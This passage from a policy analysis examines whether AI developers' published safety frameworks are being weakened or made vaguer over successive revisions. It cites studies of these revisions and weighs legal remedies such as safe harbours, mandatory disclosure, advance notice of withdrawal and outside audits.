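But a company largely controls whether it runs a safety test, and only partly controls its profits. A missed forecast may be bad luck, but a developer that skips a test it promised to run has usually made a choice, so there is a stronger case for holding it liable. Investors also learn within months whether a forecast was right. It may be years before anyone learns whether a developer will keep a promise about what it will do with a highly dangerous model, and the company gets credit for the promise in the meantime.

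The most important difference is the risk of staying silent. Investors can sue a company that hid bad results, but a user generally cannot sue a developer for failing to promise more. So the pressure that made the companies in Houston's study forecast more mostly doesn't apply to voluntary safety promises. It does apply to warnings to investors, and SB 53 creates a weaker version by requiring large developers to publish a framework. Beyond the legal minimum, more lawsuits are likely to make developers cautious about what they promise, unless the lawsuits clearly spare companies that comply.

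### Are the safety frameworks becoming less precise?

Two recent studies measured how developers have changed their frameworks. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven of the companies. Zhu counted a change as material if, for example, it altered a threshold, the strength of an obligation, or what would follow from a test result.

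Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230, or 75 per cent, weakened the commitment, removed it, or moved it to another document or a set of recommendations. Developers also added 173 new commitments. If those count as changes too, the share falls to just under half. Meta added 57 commitments in a single revision, and Google's most recent revision strengthened more commitments than it weakened.

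A commitment can become weaker without becoming vaguer. Anthropic's later definitions of a "highly capable" model were in some ways more exact than the first, but harder for a model to meet. Still, Zhu found that developers repeatedly removed numbers from their thresholds. Google had defined one danger level as AI "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates" of progress in AI research. In an update that Google said had "sharpened" its capability levels, it replaced this with acceleration from "historical rates".

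*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found the same tendency at Google and xAI, the two companies that revised their frameworks during the study. In February 2025 xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards. By August it said only that it "may" give vetted outsiders fuller versions of its publications. Google replaced the names of three oversight councils with "appropriate governance function", which makes it hard for outsiders to find out who approved a decision.

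Stelling and colleagues also scored all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent, and Anthropic's was the highest at 34 per cent. A company that matched the best framework on each criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so more precise commitments are possible. However, some of the firmest promises came from companies that do not build the most advanced models, such as G42, a developer in the United Arab Emirates that committed to an annual outside audit. Stelling and colleagues suggest that such companies may face less pressure to carry out what they write. Like Anthropic in 2023, they may be making promises that do not yet require much of them.

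Neither study shows that legal exposure caused the changes. xAI weakened its framework after the Midas Project had criticised it for lateness, but the timing doesn't show that the criticism was the cause. Anthropic blamed competition when it dropped its promise to pause. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) similarly argues that when one developer weakens its standards, others across the industry have a commercial reason to follow. Zhu found that 78 per cent of traced changes weakened a commitment before SB 53 took effect, compared with 72 per cent afterwards. The comparison covers only eight revisions, so the difference may be due to chance.

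Zhu's figures also depend on many judgments about wording. Anthropic's Claude models did the first round of classification and the reliability checks, and no person other than Zhu classified the changes independently. The overall direction held when different Claude models repeated part of the work, but the models might all make the same mistakes.

A better test would compare developers just above and just below SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold, before and after the law. There may be too few developers near the threshold for this test to work.

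### Safe harbours

A safe harbour could protect developers that make commitments in good faith. Securities law has one that can protect forecasts accompanied by meaningful warnings. SB 53 already has a narrower exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

The main objection to a safe harbour is that it can protect developers when they break a promise, as well as when they make one. If a page of warnings were enough to protect a developer that skipped a promised test, its average loss from a breach might fall from 8 back to 4, and it would again be better off breaking the promise. Johnson and colleagues found that forecasts stayed accurate under the securities safe harbour, but investors would soon have noticed inaccurate ones.

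It would be safer to protect companies only from penalties for making a commitment. For example, a legislature could shield developers from antitrust claims when they agree on a safety standard under government supervision, but leave them liable for lying about whether they follow it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends "targeted safe harbors" for good-faith safety research and auditing, provided that auditors follow best practice and the protections create no gap in liability.

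A related argument supports protecting internal investigations. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI, warns that companies sometimes bury the findings of an investigation to avoid creating evidence of negligence, as has happened in cyber insurance. It recommends disclosure requirements and a government database of anonymous incident reports. It also opposes giving certified companies blanket immunity, because they would then have little reason to do more than certification requires.

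### Mandatory minimum disclosure

If a law requires every large developer to publish certain facts, developers can't gain an advantage by staying silent, and none will attract lawsuits just for being the only one to publish its safety thresholds. SB 53 partly does this, but it lets companies choose their own thresholds and much of their wording, so it does little to prevent vague commitments.

Legislators could require companies to give more detail, such as what result would stop a release and which body decides. But nobody yet knows the right thresholds for many dangers, so a company forced to choose a number might choose one it will never reach, or optimise its models for a poor test. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that flexible frameworks can help developers learn, even though they make it harder for outsiders to hold companies to account. A legal minimum is also likely to become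 the usual standard, because lawyers would ask why a company should publish anything more.

### Notice before withdrawal

SB 53 gives a developer up to 30 days after materially changing its framework to publish the new version and a justification. A notice rule would require the developer to announce the change in advance, perhaps 60 days before it took effect, so that staff, customers and legislators could object while the old promise still applied. It would also make it harder to withdraw a safeguard just before releasing the model that needed it.

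Notice is useful only if readers can find the changes. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy dropped its promise to pause, and the company explained why at length. But Zhu found that its account did not identify 27 of the revision's 86 material changes and referred to another 31 only in general terms. The omissions included the removal of a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Across the eight revisions that came with some explanation, companies failed to fully identify 70 per cent of the weakened commitments, compared with 52 per cent of the strengthened ones.

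Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. This would take little work, since the company already knows what it has edited. Anthropic has published marked-up copies of several other revisions, although readers can still miss an important change among trivial ones.

A waiting period is more contentious. A developer that discovered a dangerous flaw in its own rule would have to keep following it until the period ended. The law could allow exceptions for emergencies, but companies would be tempted to overuse them. Some developers would also promise less if promises were harder to withdraw, though losing promises that a company would drop as soon as they became inconvenient may not matter much.

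### Outside audit

Audits make it more likely that someone discovers a breach, which can raise the average cost of a breach even if fines stay the same. They can also give compliant companies better evidence than their own assurances. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors get access to confidential records, staff and the models themselves, and examine the whole company rather than one product at a time. They define four levels of assurance, place the best current practice at the lowest, and recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and the methods for the top two levels do not exist yet.

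The main danger is that audits become a formality. An auditor who depends on the developer for fees or access has a reason to be lenient, and one who checks only whether a company followed its own framework will give a clean report to a company that promised very little. Anthropic's earlier policy provided for outside reviews about once a year, but these covered only procedure, not "substantive outcomes". Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors also judge companies against regulations and industry best practices. They also recommend that a nonprofit oversee the auditors and that the government give final approval to the nonprofit's standards.

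Audit reports could become evidence in lawsuits. A developer that invited a thorough audit and fixed the small failures it uncovered might then be easier to sue than one that had never checked for failures. A narrow safe harbour could help if it stopped claimants from using minor failures that were promptly corrected, while allowing suits over serious or concealed ones. Courts would still have to decide which failures were minor, but they would have an independent record to work from.
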